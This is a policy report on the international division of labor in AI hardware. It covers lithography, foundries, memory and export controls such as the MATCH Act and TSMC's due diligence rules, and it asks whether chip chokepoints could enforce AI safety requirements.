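# The International Division of Labor in AI and the Enforcement of Safety Rules at Chokepoints

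## Which countries do what in AI, and what makes a step a chokepoint

In the international division of labor in artificial intelligence, countries specialize in different steps of building an AI system. American companies design most of the processors and train most of the strongest models. A Dutch company builds the machines that print the finest circuits, a Taiwanese company manufactures the chips, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, attribute such specialization to efficiency, because an organization that sticks to one process gets better at it. The organization also comes to depend on whoever performs the other processes.

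A chokepoint is a step with so few suppliers that whoever governs them can cut off everyone downstream. Governments apply two kinds of rules to AI production. Access rules determine who may obtain inputs such as chips, machines or computing time, and safety requirements determine how any developer builds, tests, secures or releases a model. Most rules now in force at chokepoints are access rules, while most safety requirements come from places that control few of the inputs, especially the European Union. Much of the policy debate therefore concerns whether a government could use its control over chips to enforce safety requirements.

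No country performs every step of AI production. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) compares countries across the layers of production, from minerals to applications, and concludes that full self-sufficiency is out of reach for almost all of them. Its chart places the United States among the leaders in every layer except physical inputs, and China among the leaders in every layer. China's place in hardware is based on chip design and overstates its strength. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running set of estimates from the research institute Epoch AI, projects that the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

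### From design software to a trained model

Making an AI chip, a processor for training and running AI models, starts with its design. Engineers at a company such as Nvidia, in California, lay out billions of transistors with specialized software and license some ready-made blocks of circuitry, called core intellectual property. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* reports that American firms sold 96 percent of the design software around 2021, based on a supply-chain database from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University. The United States also held 52 percent of core intellectual property, and Arm, a British company with a Japanese owner, held 43 percent.

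Nvidia does not own a factory, so it sends the design to a foundry, which makes chips for other companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The foundry builds the chip in layers on a disk of silicon. One machine deposits a thin film, another coats it with a light-sensitive chemical, a lithography scanner projects the circuit pattern onto it through a stencil (the photomask), and an etching tool carves the pattern into the film. The cycle repeats dozens of times.

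The finest layers of a chip need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the scanners. ASML also had 91 percent of the market for immersion lithography, the most advanced form of the previous generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV), in Lin's data, and Nikon of Japan had the rest. American firms made 91 percent of one important class of deposition tools, and Japanese firms made 96 percent of the machines that coat wafers with the light-sensitive chemical. TSMC's Taiwanese plants therefore run on Dutch, American and Japanese equipment.

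A fast processor wastes most of its speed if data reaches it slowly, so AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked and wired together vertically. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply essentially all of it. According to the market researcher Counterpoint, SK Hynix had about 57 percent of HBM sales in the third quarter of 2025, Samsung 22 percent and Micron 21 percent. Advanced packaging then joins the memory and processor on a single base. TSMC also does close to 90 percent of this work, according to Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*.

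The finished chips go into data centers. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States held about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power in large clusters and China held 15 percent. The European Union had less than 5 percent, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that credits Epoch and the Federal Reserve. The American lead has since grown. The United States took 78 percent of the AI computing power that countries acquired in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* by the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), which draws on Epoch's customs data. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10 percent by performance, because it relies on weaker chips.

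A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the strongest level of the day. It produces a model by running thousands of chips together in a data center for weeks or months. American companies lead at this stage too. Epoch finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Ruberry (2026) reported in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* that China leads earlier in the chain, with about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make chips.

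| Step | Leading jurisdiction | Approximate share | Year of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths for chipmaking | China | 90% | 2026 |
| Chip design software | United States | 96% | about 2021 (ETO) |
| Core intellectual property | United States | 52% (United Kingdom 43%) | about 2021 (ETO) |
| EUV lithography machines | Netherlands | 100% | 2026 |
| DUV immersion lithography machines | Netherlands | 91% (Japan 9%) | about 2021 (ETO) |
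| Plasma deposition tools | United States | 91% | about 2021 (ETO) |
| Wafer-coating tools for lithography | Japan | 96% | about 2021 (ETO) |
| AI chip design | United States | Nvidia alone over 60% of computing power in use | 2026 |
| Fabrication of leading AI chips | Taiwan | nearly 100% | 2026 |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | 79% | 2025 |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | close to 90% | 2026 |
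| AI data centers | United States | 75% of capacity; 78% of new computing power | 2025; first half of 2026 |
| Trained models | United States | OpenAI and Anthropic earn about ten times as much from AI as China's six leading firms | 2026 |

The 2021 figures predate the American export controls of October 2022. Those controls gave Chinese toolmakers a strong reason to expand, so today's shares may be lower in less advanced equipment.

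### When a large market share becomes a chokepoint

Akimitsu measures the concentration of each step with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which antitrust authorities use. The index is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares, so a market with a single supplier scores 10,000. The HBM shares above give 57² + 22² + 21² = 4,174, which is the figure Akimitsu reports. American agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Concentration rises steeply toward the physical inputs, from about 1,150 for the use of frontier models and 1,410 for cloud computing to 8,100 for advanced packaging and 10,000 for leading-chip lithography.

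This scale measures market power better than government power. Cloud computing looks competitive because several firms share the market, but the largest are American and subject to the same export controls. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

A high market share does not always give a government much leverage. Japan made 88 percent of wafer handlers in Lin's data, but the technology is fairly simple and five other countries also make it, so a Japanese cutoff would soon lose its effect. Design software is harder to replace, but a program is easier to copy and move than a machine the size of a bus. The strongest chokepoints have few suppliers and substitutes that take a long time to develop. EUV lithography, for example, took decades and billions of dollars to develop.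 Akimitsu adds that the danger for a buyer is losing an input altogether, because each input is such a small part of the final cost that even a sharp rise in its price would barely affect the total.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in a 2019 article, *Weaponized Interdependence*, why control of a step can give one state power over another. They argued that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new participant gains most by joining where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they called the panopticon effect, and shut rivals out, which they called the chokepoint effect. Their leading example was SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money, and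 in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

Farrell and Newman held that the state also needs laws and agencies that can act on the hub. Taiwan hosts the most important factory in AI, but much of the law that decides whom the factory may serve is American. The theory also implies that every use of a chokepoint gives the target a reason to build its own supply, and Akimitsu's data suggest that this is often possible. For every mineral with reported reserves, concentration is lowest in the ground and highest at the refinery, so the concentration at the refinery comes from investment decisions that other governments can imitate.

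### Why computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms

An AI model needs data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern and give four reasons.

Computing power is detectable, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in a building with heavy cooling and power lines, which satellites can photograph. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, if necessary by unplugging it, and a chip busy with one customer's work cannot do another's at the same time. It is quantifiable, because an official can count chips and look up their speed. Few companies can make the chips. Data and algorithms lack most of these properties, since almost anyone can easily copy a published paper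 or dataset. Sastry and colleagues recall that the American government tried in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Researchers are hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do to control them.

A finished model is harder to control than the chips used to train it. Running one copy takes far less compute than training did, and thieves can steal the trained parameters. If the developer publishes them, as with open-weight models, anyone with enough computing power can run the model. Sastry and colleagues therefore want rules to begin at the training stage.

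The case for compute controls has a weakness that its proponents acknowledge. A satellite image can show a data center but nothing about the model inside. To learn about the model, a regulator needs reports from the operator, which raises questions of privacy and trade secrets. Better algorithms also let developers do more with less hardware. The AI Index reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Compute controls are therefore effective at the frontier but stop working for capabilities that were at the frontier a few years earlier.

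### Where the chips are

If rules are easiest to enforce on machines within a state's own territory, the location of data centers matters. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, was the first attempt to map where they are. It suggests that a state without the big AI developers of the United States or the large market of the European Union might still be able to check what runs in the data centers on its soil.

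Three researchers listed every region, or cluster of data centers near one city, where six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, offered services in October 2023. They then recorded which Nvidia chips customers could rent in each. Of 187 regions in 39 countries, 101 offered such chips. China had 27 of these and the United States 22, together almost half. The newest chip, the H100, was available in nine regions, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. The study divided the world into a "Compute North" with chips suited to training, a "Compute South" with older chips better suited to running finished models, and a "Compute Desert" with no public cloud AI chips. Most countries were in the desert.

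The method counted regions rather than chips, so a region with a few hundred processors counted as much as one with 50,000, and it left out private clusters and Google's own processors. That is how China could come out ahead. The specialists the researchers interviewed expected a count of chips to widen the American lead, and later data support that expectation. According to *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026), the United States had 67 percent of the power capacity of AI-oriented data centers in 2024 and will have 73 percent in 2030. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that Epoch counted more than 60 giant sites in operation or under construction in July 2026, three of them in China.

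New hosts have also appeared. The 2023 census found no rentable Nvidia chips in the United Arab Emirates, where developers now plan a five-gigawatt campus. But *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 paper, cautions that a cluster's location does not determine who uses it, because many clusters rent out their chips over the network. A developer in one country can therefore train a model in a second country on chips owned by a company from a third. All three governments have some claim to regulate the run, but each can see only part of it.

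### How American rules reach foreign factories, and how they count

The United States extends its authority abroad through the foreign direct product rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, applies it to goods made outside the country with American technology. The rule covers a foreign product that comes directly from certain American technology or software, or from a plant whose essential equipment does. The product must also be of a listed type and headed to a listed country or company.

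If a Chinese firm designs an advanced AI chip with American software and orders it from a Taiwanese foundry that uses American deposition tools, the foundry needs a licence from Washington, although neither company is American. Under the US foreign direct product rule, either the software or the tools would be enough to require one. The US Bureau of Industry and Security used the rule against Huawei in 2020 and extended it to advanced chips for China in October 2022. Foundries comply because they cannot run without American tools and service. The Netherlands has its own chokepoint in lithography machines, which are the target of the MATCH Act, an American proposal.

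BIS uses total processing performance (TPP) to decide which chips the rules cover. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 16,000. The chip handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast, but its score stays the same because those numbers are half as long. In October 2023 BIS set its main threshold at 4,800, with further tests of performance per square millimeter to catch some smaller chips.

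Unlike TPP, which measures a chip, a FLOP threshold applies to a model. It is the amount of training computation, counted in arithmetic operations, above which a law sets extra rules for the model. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier developers starts at 10²⁶.

A small calculation connects the two measures. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. Suppose a developer has 10,000 of them and gets 40 percent of their top speed in practice:

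10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

With 10,000 H100s, the developer crosses the European threshold in 29 days. Crossing the Californian one would take ten times as long, or 100,000 chips in the same time. With chips that score 4,800, the developer would need about 33,000 to cross the European threshold in 29 days, along with more electricity and networking. An access rule at that score therefore makes a large training run more expensive but not impossible. A regulator who looks only at national totals would miss the run, because 10,000 H100s are less than a thousandth of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that the AI Index counted worldwide.

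### When a developer moves

Jurisdiction shopping means placing a company, a data center or a training run where the rules are weaker in order to avoid stricter ones. It pays only under a certain condition:

saving on compliance > cost of delay + cost of lost chips + cost of lost customers

A developer that moves abroad saves the difference between what the rules cost it at home and what they cost in the new place. If testing and security rules cost $60 million a year at home and $10 million abroad, moving saves $50 million. But if the move delays a model by two months, perhaps because the new data center is not ready, and the model would earn $40 million a month, the delay alone costs $80 million and the developer stays. If the home government instead forbids the model's release for a year, staying costs $480 million in lost revenue, and the developer has good reason to leave, provided it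 can still get chips and reach its customers.

The type of rule matters as much as its cost. A rule that covers everyone operating in a country stops applying to a developer that leaves. If the supplier of chips attaches the same requirement to every sale, the developer must meet it wherever it goes and saves nothing on compliance by moving. A country can also require compliance from anyone who sells there, though a developer can avoid the rule by giving up those customers.

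Merchant shipping has long faced this problem. A ship at sea is subject to the law of the state whose flag it flies, and an owner of almost any nationality may register in Panama, Liberia or the Marshall Islands. In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned tanker under the Liberian flag, broke up off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil. European maritime authorities responded with the Paris Memorandum of Understanding of 1982. Under it they inspect foreign ships in their ports, detain those with serious defects until the owner repairs them, and can ban repeat offenders. They are no more lenient with ships whose flag state never ratified the safety conventions. Owners can still choose a lenient flag, but a ship delivering cargo to Rotterdam is subject to inspection there.

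Chips are like the port in this comparison, because a frontier developer has to get them from somewhere. But while a port officer who boards a ship can see a cracked hull, a customs officer who opens a crate of processors learns nothing about the model they will train, and the training may not start for months.

Whether a step could serve as a port for AI therefore depends on who holds it, which government has authority over that holder, and whether that government has attached an access rule or a safety requirement. It also depends on whether the rule binds the supplier, the data center or the developer, how anyone checks compliance, and how companies have got around it. If the rule covers only access to chips, it also matters whether the same step could carry a requirement on the models trained on those chips.

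## Dutch lithography machines and the American attempt to govern them

ASML assembles its lithography machines in Veldhoven, in the Netherlands, and needs a licence from the Dutch government to export the advanced ones. American officials have pressed the Dutch since 2018 to keep those machines out of China. In 2026 members of Congress proposed going further with the MATCH Act, which would let the United States impose its own controls on an ally's machines if the ally's controls fall short.

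### What the machines do and who makes their parts

The finest detail a lithography scanner can print depends on the wavelength of its light (λ) and on its numerical aperture (NA), a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics gather:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ ÷ NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, and k₁ is a factor that engineers can reduce to about 0.3. Immersion DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers and keep a film of water between the last lens and the silicon, which raises the NA to 1.35. Standard EUV machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers and have an NA of 0.33.

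Immersion DUV: 0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 43 nanometers

EUV: 0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 12 nanometers

A chipmaker without EUV can still print details finer than 43 nanometers by exposing the same layer several times with shifted patterns. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds alignment errors that ruin some chips. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry, has made processors for Huawei this way, so American legislators now want to control the older machines too.

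EUV light is hard to produce. Inside the machine, a generator releases about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, and a laser turns each droplet into a plasma that emits the light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors. ASML could not build the machine without parts from both Germany and the United States. It buys the mirrors from Zeiss and the laser from Trumpf, both German companies. The light source comes from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, and ASML builds other modules in Connecticut.

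American national laboratories did much of the early research on EUV lithography in the 1990s, with money from a group of companies led by Intel. ASML joined that effort in 1999, while its Japanese rivals Nikon and Canon eventually gave up on EUV. Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in ASML in 2012 to help pay for development, but chipmakers began mass production with the machines only around 2019. ASML sold 53 EUV machines in 2023 and 44 in 2024, when it also sold 129 immersion machines. TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron buy nearly all the EUV machines.

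### How the Dutch controls grew

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed the export of one EUV machine to SMIC. American officials lobbied against the sale, the Dutch let the licence lapse in 2019, and ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

Chinese buyers could get immersion machines for longer. The United States restricted sales of its own advanced chipmaking tools in October 2022, and about eleven months later, in September 2023, the Dutch began requiring a licence for ASML's newer immersion models. In October 2023 the American government claimed authority over sales of two older models to advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch took over the licensing of those models in September 2024, again about eleven months after the Americans acted, and added some measuring and inspection equipment to their controls in April 2025.

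These rules control access to the machines. Dutch officials examine the buyer and the likely use, but they have no say over any model later trained on the resulting chips. Compliance is fairly easy to check, because ASML's own engineers install each scanner and know where it is. Chinese firms have mostly avoided the controls lawfully, by buying machines before a rule took effect or for factories that made less advanced chips. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 41 percent in 2024, although ASML attributed part of the rise to filling a backlog of old orders.

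Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican and a sponsor of the MATCH Act, also argued that Beijing uses front companies to get around controls on named firms (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026).

### What the MATCH Act would do

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on April 2. It gives officials 60 days to list the world's chokepoint tools. A tool belongs on the list if it depends on American technology and no "country of concern" (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba) makes it in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The list must include every immersion DUV machine, whatever its precision, along with several kinds of etching and deposition tools.

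The House bill combines a rule on tools with a rule on factories. Under the rule on tools, ASML could not sell an immersion machine to any Chinese-owned factory, even one that makes chips for cars. Factories in China that foreign companies already own, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an, are exempt. The rule on factories covers any item containing American technology, including spare parts, if the buyer is a listed Chinese company or one of its affiliates. The bill names fifteen firms as threats, of which five are chip companies (SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC) and ten supply chipmaking equipment.

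Some of these firms already face American restrictions. The Commerce Department added Huawei to its Entity List in 2019, SMIC in 2020 and YMTC in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware. Companies on the list need a licence to buy American goods. Officials must still examine each subsidiary separately and may grant licences. The House bill would automatically cover subsidiaries and any factory that a listed company has ever owned.

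For allies, the important provision is the deadline. If the Netherlands refused to ban exports of immersion machines to all of China, American diplomats would have 150 days from the day the bill became law to persuade it. If they failed, the Commerce Department would have to claim authority over the machines itself, either through the foreign direct product rule or by restricting the American parts inside them.

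The MATCH Act defines American technology so broadly that it would almost certainly cover an ASML scanner. Ordinary export rules generally don't apply to a foreign product bound for China if less than 25 percent of its value is controlled American content. The House text lowers that limit to zero and adds any product containing chips presumably made with American tools. If ASML shipped a scanner to Shanghai anyway, the US government could fine it or cut it off from American technology, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Losing the light source from San Diego would stop EUV production. Once the Dutch adopted matching controls, Washington could lift its own, but it would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the Dutch had weakened theirs.

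Four senators, two from each party, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) on April 13. It puts more weight on diplomacy and asks officials to consider "positive incentives" for allies. Officials could impose controls on an ally's exports only after certifying that talks with that country had failed and that further delay would harm American security.

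Under the Senate text, a tool stops qualifying as a chokepoint if countries of concern can meet 75 percent of their own demand with versions that chipmakers elsewhere would be willing to use. Immersion machines stay on the list even if they meet that test.

Equipment makers in the United States and abroad objected to the House bill, and Baumgartner offered a milder text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). Freifeld reported for Reuters in April that Baumgartner had dropped the countrywide ban on cryogenic etching tools, which Lam Research of California and Tokyo Electron make. He kept the ban on immersion DUV machines.

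| | House bill, April 2 | Senate bill, April 13 | House committee text, April 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Licences for sales | Denied | Denied | Presumption of denial |
| Licences for servicing | Denied | Denied | Required, with no set policy of denial |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

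The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the milder text on April 22. In June Baumgartner proposed adding a similar version to the annual defense bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). That version no longer named Huawei or Hua Hong, and it required officials to consult allies when drawing up the list of tools. By August the Senate's defense bill also contained a version of the MATCH Act, and Semafor reported that three conservative groups were urging House leaders to keep it in the bill.

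The matter was still open in early December. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The negotiators had kept the 150 days but softened the rule on servicing, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Then Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, called the proposal too broad and suggested that it might not make it into the defense bill. On December 8, the Dutch technology news site IO+ reported in *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was on his way to Washington to argue against the proposal.

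### The quarrel between Washington and The Hague

The sponsors' main complaint is that allied companies sell China the tools that American companies may not. If Tokyo Electron fills an order that Lam Research has to refuse, the American firm loses money and the Chinese factory opens anyway. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said in a statement that Ricketts's office published that chipmaking equipment is the Netherlands' largest export to China. The argument is strong where American and foreign companies make similar tools, but weaker for immersion lithography, because ASML has no American rival. The case for controlling immersion machines depends on keeping China from making advanced chips, regardless of who would have made the sale.

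Dutch officials object mainly to the United States deciding what ASML can export. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in November that the government had told Politico the bill's reach over ASML was unacceptable between partners. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, likewise said, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed."

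The Dutch have acted when Washington asked, stopping the EUV sale and twice tightening the rules on immersion machines. But they took about eleven months each time, longer than any deadline in the bills, even with extensions. If the Dutch moved at their usual speed, they would therefore trigger the American takeover. Congress could give allies a year and lose little, except that Chinese firms would have longer to stockpile. The bills already require officials who extend the deadline to explain how they will prevent stockpiling.

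ASML has a financial interest in the outcome. Published figures for China's share of its sales range from a fifth to a third, depending on the year and on what counts as sales. The 33 percent in NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools* matches China's share of machine sales in 2025. Manufacturing Dive's figure for that year, about 30 percent, comes from ASML's annual report and includes service and upgrades. It amounts to almost €10 billion of the company's €32.7 billion in total sales. ASML forecasts a share of one fifth for 2026, when it expects Chinese orders to shrink. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put the sales at risk at up to $9 billion.

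ASML's executives also argue that bans are self-defeating. Peter Wennink, then the chief executive, warned in January 2023 that China would eventually develop the machines itself if it could not buy them. But Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without these tools China would probably be unable to make its own chips for years.

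Both men could be right. They disagree about whether a few years of delay are worth a stronger Chinese competitor afterward. That trade-off makes sense for someone who expects AI to become decisive within five years, but not for someone who expects a twenty-year contest. ASML's warning is also weaker than it was before 2019, since Chinese engineers already have a reason to replace EUV machines. But an immersion ban would also give them a reason to replace the machines that Chinese factories use every day, including for ordinary chips.

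China could punish ASML for complying with American rules. In April 2026, its State Council issued regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign laws that Beijing believes are unlawfully applied outside the country that passed them. ASML could then face American penalties for servicing a machine in Shanghai and Chinese penalties for refusing.

### Whether a lithography licence could carry a safety requirement

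None of the bills mentions how a developer tests or secures a model. Officials would base their decisions on a factory's location, its owner and the chips it makes. Such a rule would cut off chips to a careful Chinese developer while still allowing them to a careless American one. The Dutch government could in principle make its licences depend on safety. It might, for example, license EUV machine sales only to foundries that refuse to make chips for developers without an independent safety test. The machines have five main buyers, so the government would have few contracts to negotiate.

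But a scanner is far removed from any particular model. Suppose one EUV machine makes about a million exposures a year, which is roughly 120 an hour around the clock. Suppose too that each disk of silicon needs 20 exposures and yields 40 good processors of the size of an Nvidia H100:

1,000,000 ÷ 20 × 40 = 2 million processors a year

One scanner could equip 200 developers every year with 10,000 H100s each, enough for each developer to cross the European FLOP threshold in about a month. The Dutch official who signs the scanner's licence cannot know who those developers will be. Governments guard the machines so closely because, at this capacity, even a few that reached the wrong factory would matter.

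The long delay between licensing a machine and training a model makes the problem worse. Engineers need months to install a scanner and prepare it for production, and each silicon wafer then spends about three months or more in the factory. Packaging the chips, building the data center and training the model take many more months. A licence condition set in January 2027 might not affect a finished model until 2029, and the machine could still be running in the 2040s. The safety tests a government can write in 2027 may be useless by then.

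Servicing shortens this delay because a scanner needs constant care. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' factories to adjust tools and replace parts. Some experts think that advanced tools in China would stop working within a year without these staff, though that estimate may be too high, since Chinese factories can train their own technicians and store spare parts. Even so, a factory that depends on a supplier every week has to consider what the supplier's government wants, whereas a government that has only approved a sale loses most of its influence once the machine ships.

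The House and Senate bills define servicing broadly enough to include software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. Banning all of these would end the influence at once, because a factory would have no service left to lose. The permission rule in the December draft would preserve that influence better, since officials could renew, narrow or withdraw permission as the factory's conduct changed. ASML has much the same influence over the factories outside China that supply American developers. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that the company could disable TSMC's EUV machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan.

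Cutting off service for TSMC's scanners is too severe a threat for most safety violations. If a developer in California skipped a required test and a government responded by stopping the servicing, it would also halt chips for phones, hospitals and every other AI company. TSMC might therefore doubt that the threat was serious. A credible penalty would have to fall only on the customer that broke the rule. ASML's engineers see only the machine, but the foundry knows who ordered the chips.

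## Taiwanese foundries and Korean memory: checking the customer before the chip is made

Since January 2025, American rules have required foundries to look into unfamiliar chip designers before shipping them advanced chips. Because TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make the memory for them, checks at these four companies cover almost every AI chip made outside China.

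### Why so few companies make the chips and their memory

TSMC opened in 1987 to make other companies' designs and sell none of its own, so a designer could send it a new circuit without helping a competitor. Its customers' combined orders paid for each new generation of equipment, and rivals struggled to match the spending. Lin quotes a price of about $150 million for an EUV machine, and a leading factory needs many of them. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, gave up on the 7-nanometer generation in 2018, and Intel fell years behind its own schedule. Samsung still makes advanced chips for other companies but has had trouble getting as many working chips from each wafer as TSMC does.

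Nearly every major AI chip also relies on TSMC's packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS. A designer who moved production elsewhere would have to change the packaging too.

Bankruptcies reduced the number of memory makers. A memory factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, and by the time it opens, the industry has often built too many and prices have collapsed. CNAS counts more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s and three main ones today. Germany's Qimonda failed in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012, after which Micron bought Elpida. SK Hynix developed the first HBM with the American designer AMD in 2013, when few buyers wanted it, so it had years of practice in stacking memory by the time AI companies needed it.

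### Who gets chips in a shortage

TSMC and the large memory makers entered the AI boom cautiously, investing less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. A new chip factory takes two to four years to build. In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that demand for its advanced processes was about three times what it could supply. Customers have already booked TSMC's 2-nanometer capacity through 2028.

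Memory is just as scarce. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so every extra stack leaves less capacity for phone and laptop memory. Some memory prices rose more than 600 percent in 2025, and the head of SK Hynix has said the shortage could last until 2030.

TSMC worries that AI demand may fade, so it reserves capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices. CNAS cites reports that TSMC turned down requests for more capacity from Nvidia and from Broadcom, which designs Google's AI chips. A young AI company therefore has to get its chips through a firm that already has capacity at TSMC, usually Nvidia or a large cloud provider.

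The shortage has also drawn the American government into deciding who gets foundry capacity. In January BIS (2026) began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. The exporter must certify that making them will not divert foundry capacity from American customers. CNAS doubts that anyone could honestly certify this, because the H200 competes with newer chips for wafers, memory and packaging. Events in March 2026 support that doubt: when H200 sales to China stalled, Nvidia moved the TSMC capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips, which American companies had ordered.

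### TSMC parts in Huawei's chips

The foreign direct product rule had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei without an American licence since 2020. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip and found that TSMC had made its processor die, the piece of silicon cut from the wafer. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company linked to Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining machines. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

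Sophgo had products of its own, and TSMC could lawfully make chips for it if they stayed below the American performance limits. TSMC relied largely on Sophgo to tell it how fast the chip was and where it would go.

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. Huawei's next chip, the 910C, combines two of them and has a TPP of about 12,800, four-fifths of an H100's. Two million dies would make one million 910Cs, with the computing power of 800,000 H100s, before any losses in packaging.

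In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with advanced chips for AI. In January 2025 it added Sophgo to the Entity List in a group of 16 companies, two of them in Singapore. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might face a fine of more than $1 billion.

### The due diligence rule of January 2025

The same month, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) shifted the burden of proof to the foundry. When a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip of the 16/14-nanometer generation or finer, even a phone processor, BIS presumes that the chip is a controlled AI chip made for data centers. The exporter must rebut this presumption or follow all the licensing rules for AI chips.

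According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, a chip with a TPP below 4,800 normally escapes the strictest controls if its designer did not intend it for data centers. The presumption that a chip is designed for data centers removes that exemption. A foundry can rebut the presumption if one of four parties vouches for the chip.

| Who vouches | What they must state | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Approved designer | The chip's TPP and performance density are below the limits | BIS has vetted the designer and put it on a list |
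| Authorized designer | The same | The foundry vets the designer and reports its orders to BIS every quarter |
| The foundry | The finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors | The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under an American arms embargo |
| Approved packaging company | The same | BIS has vetted the company and put it on a list |

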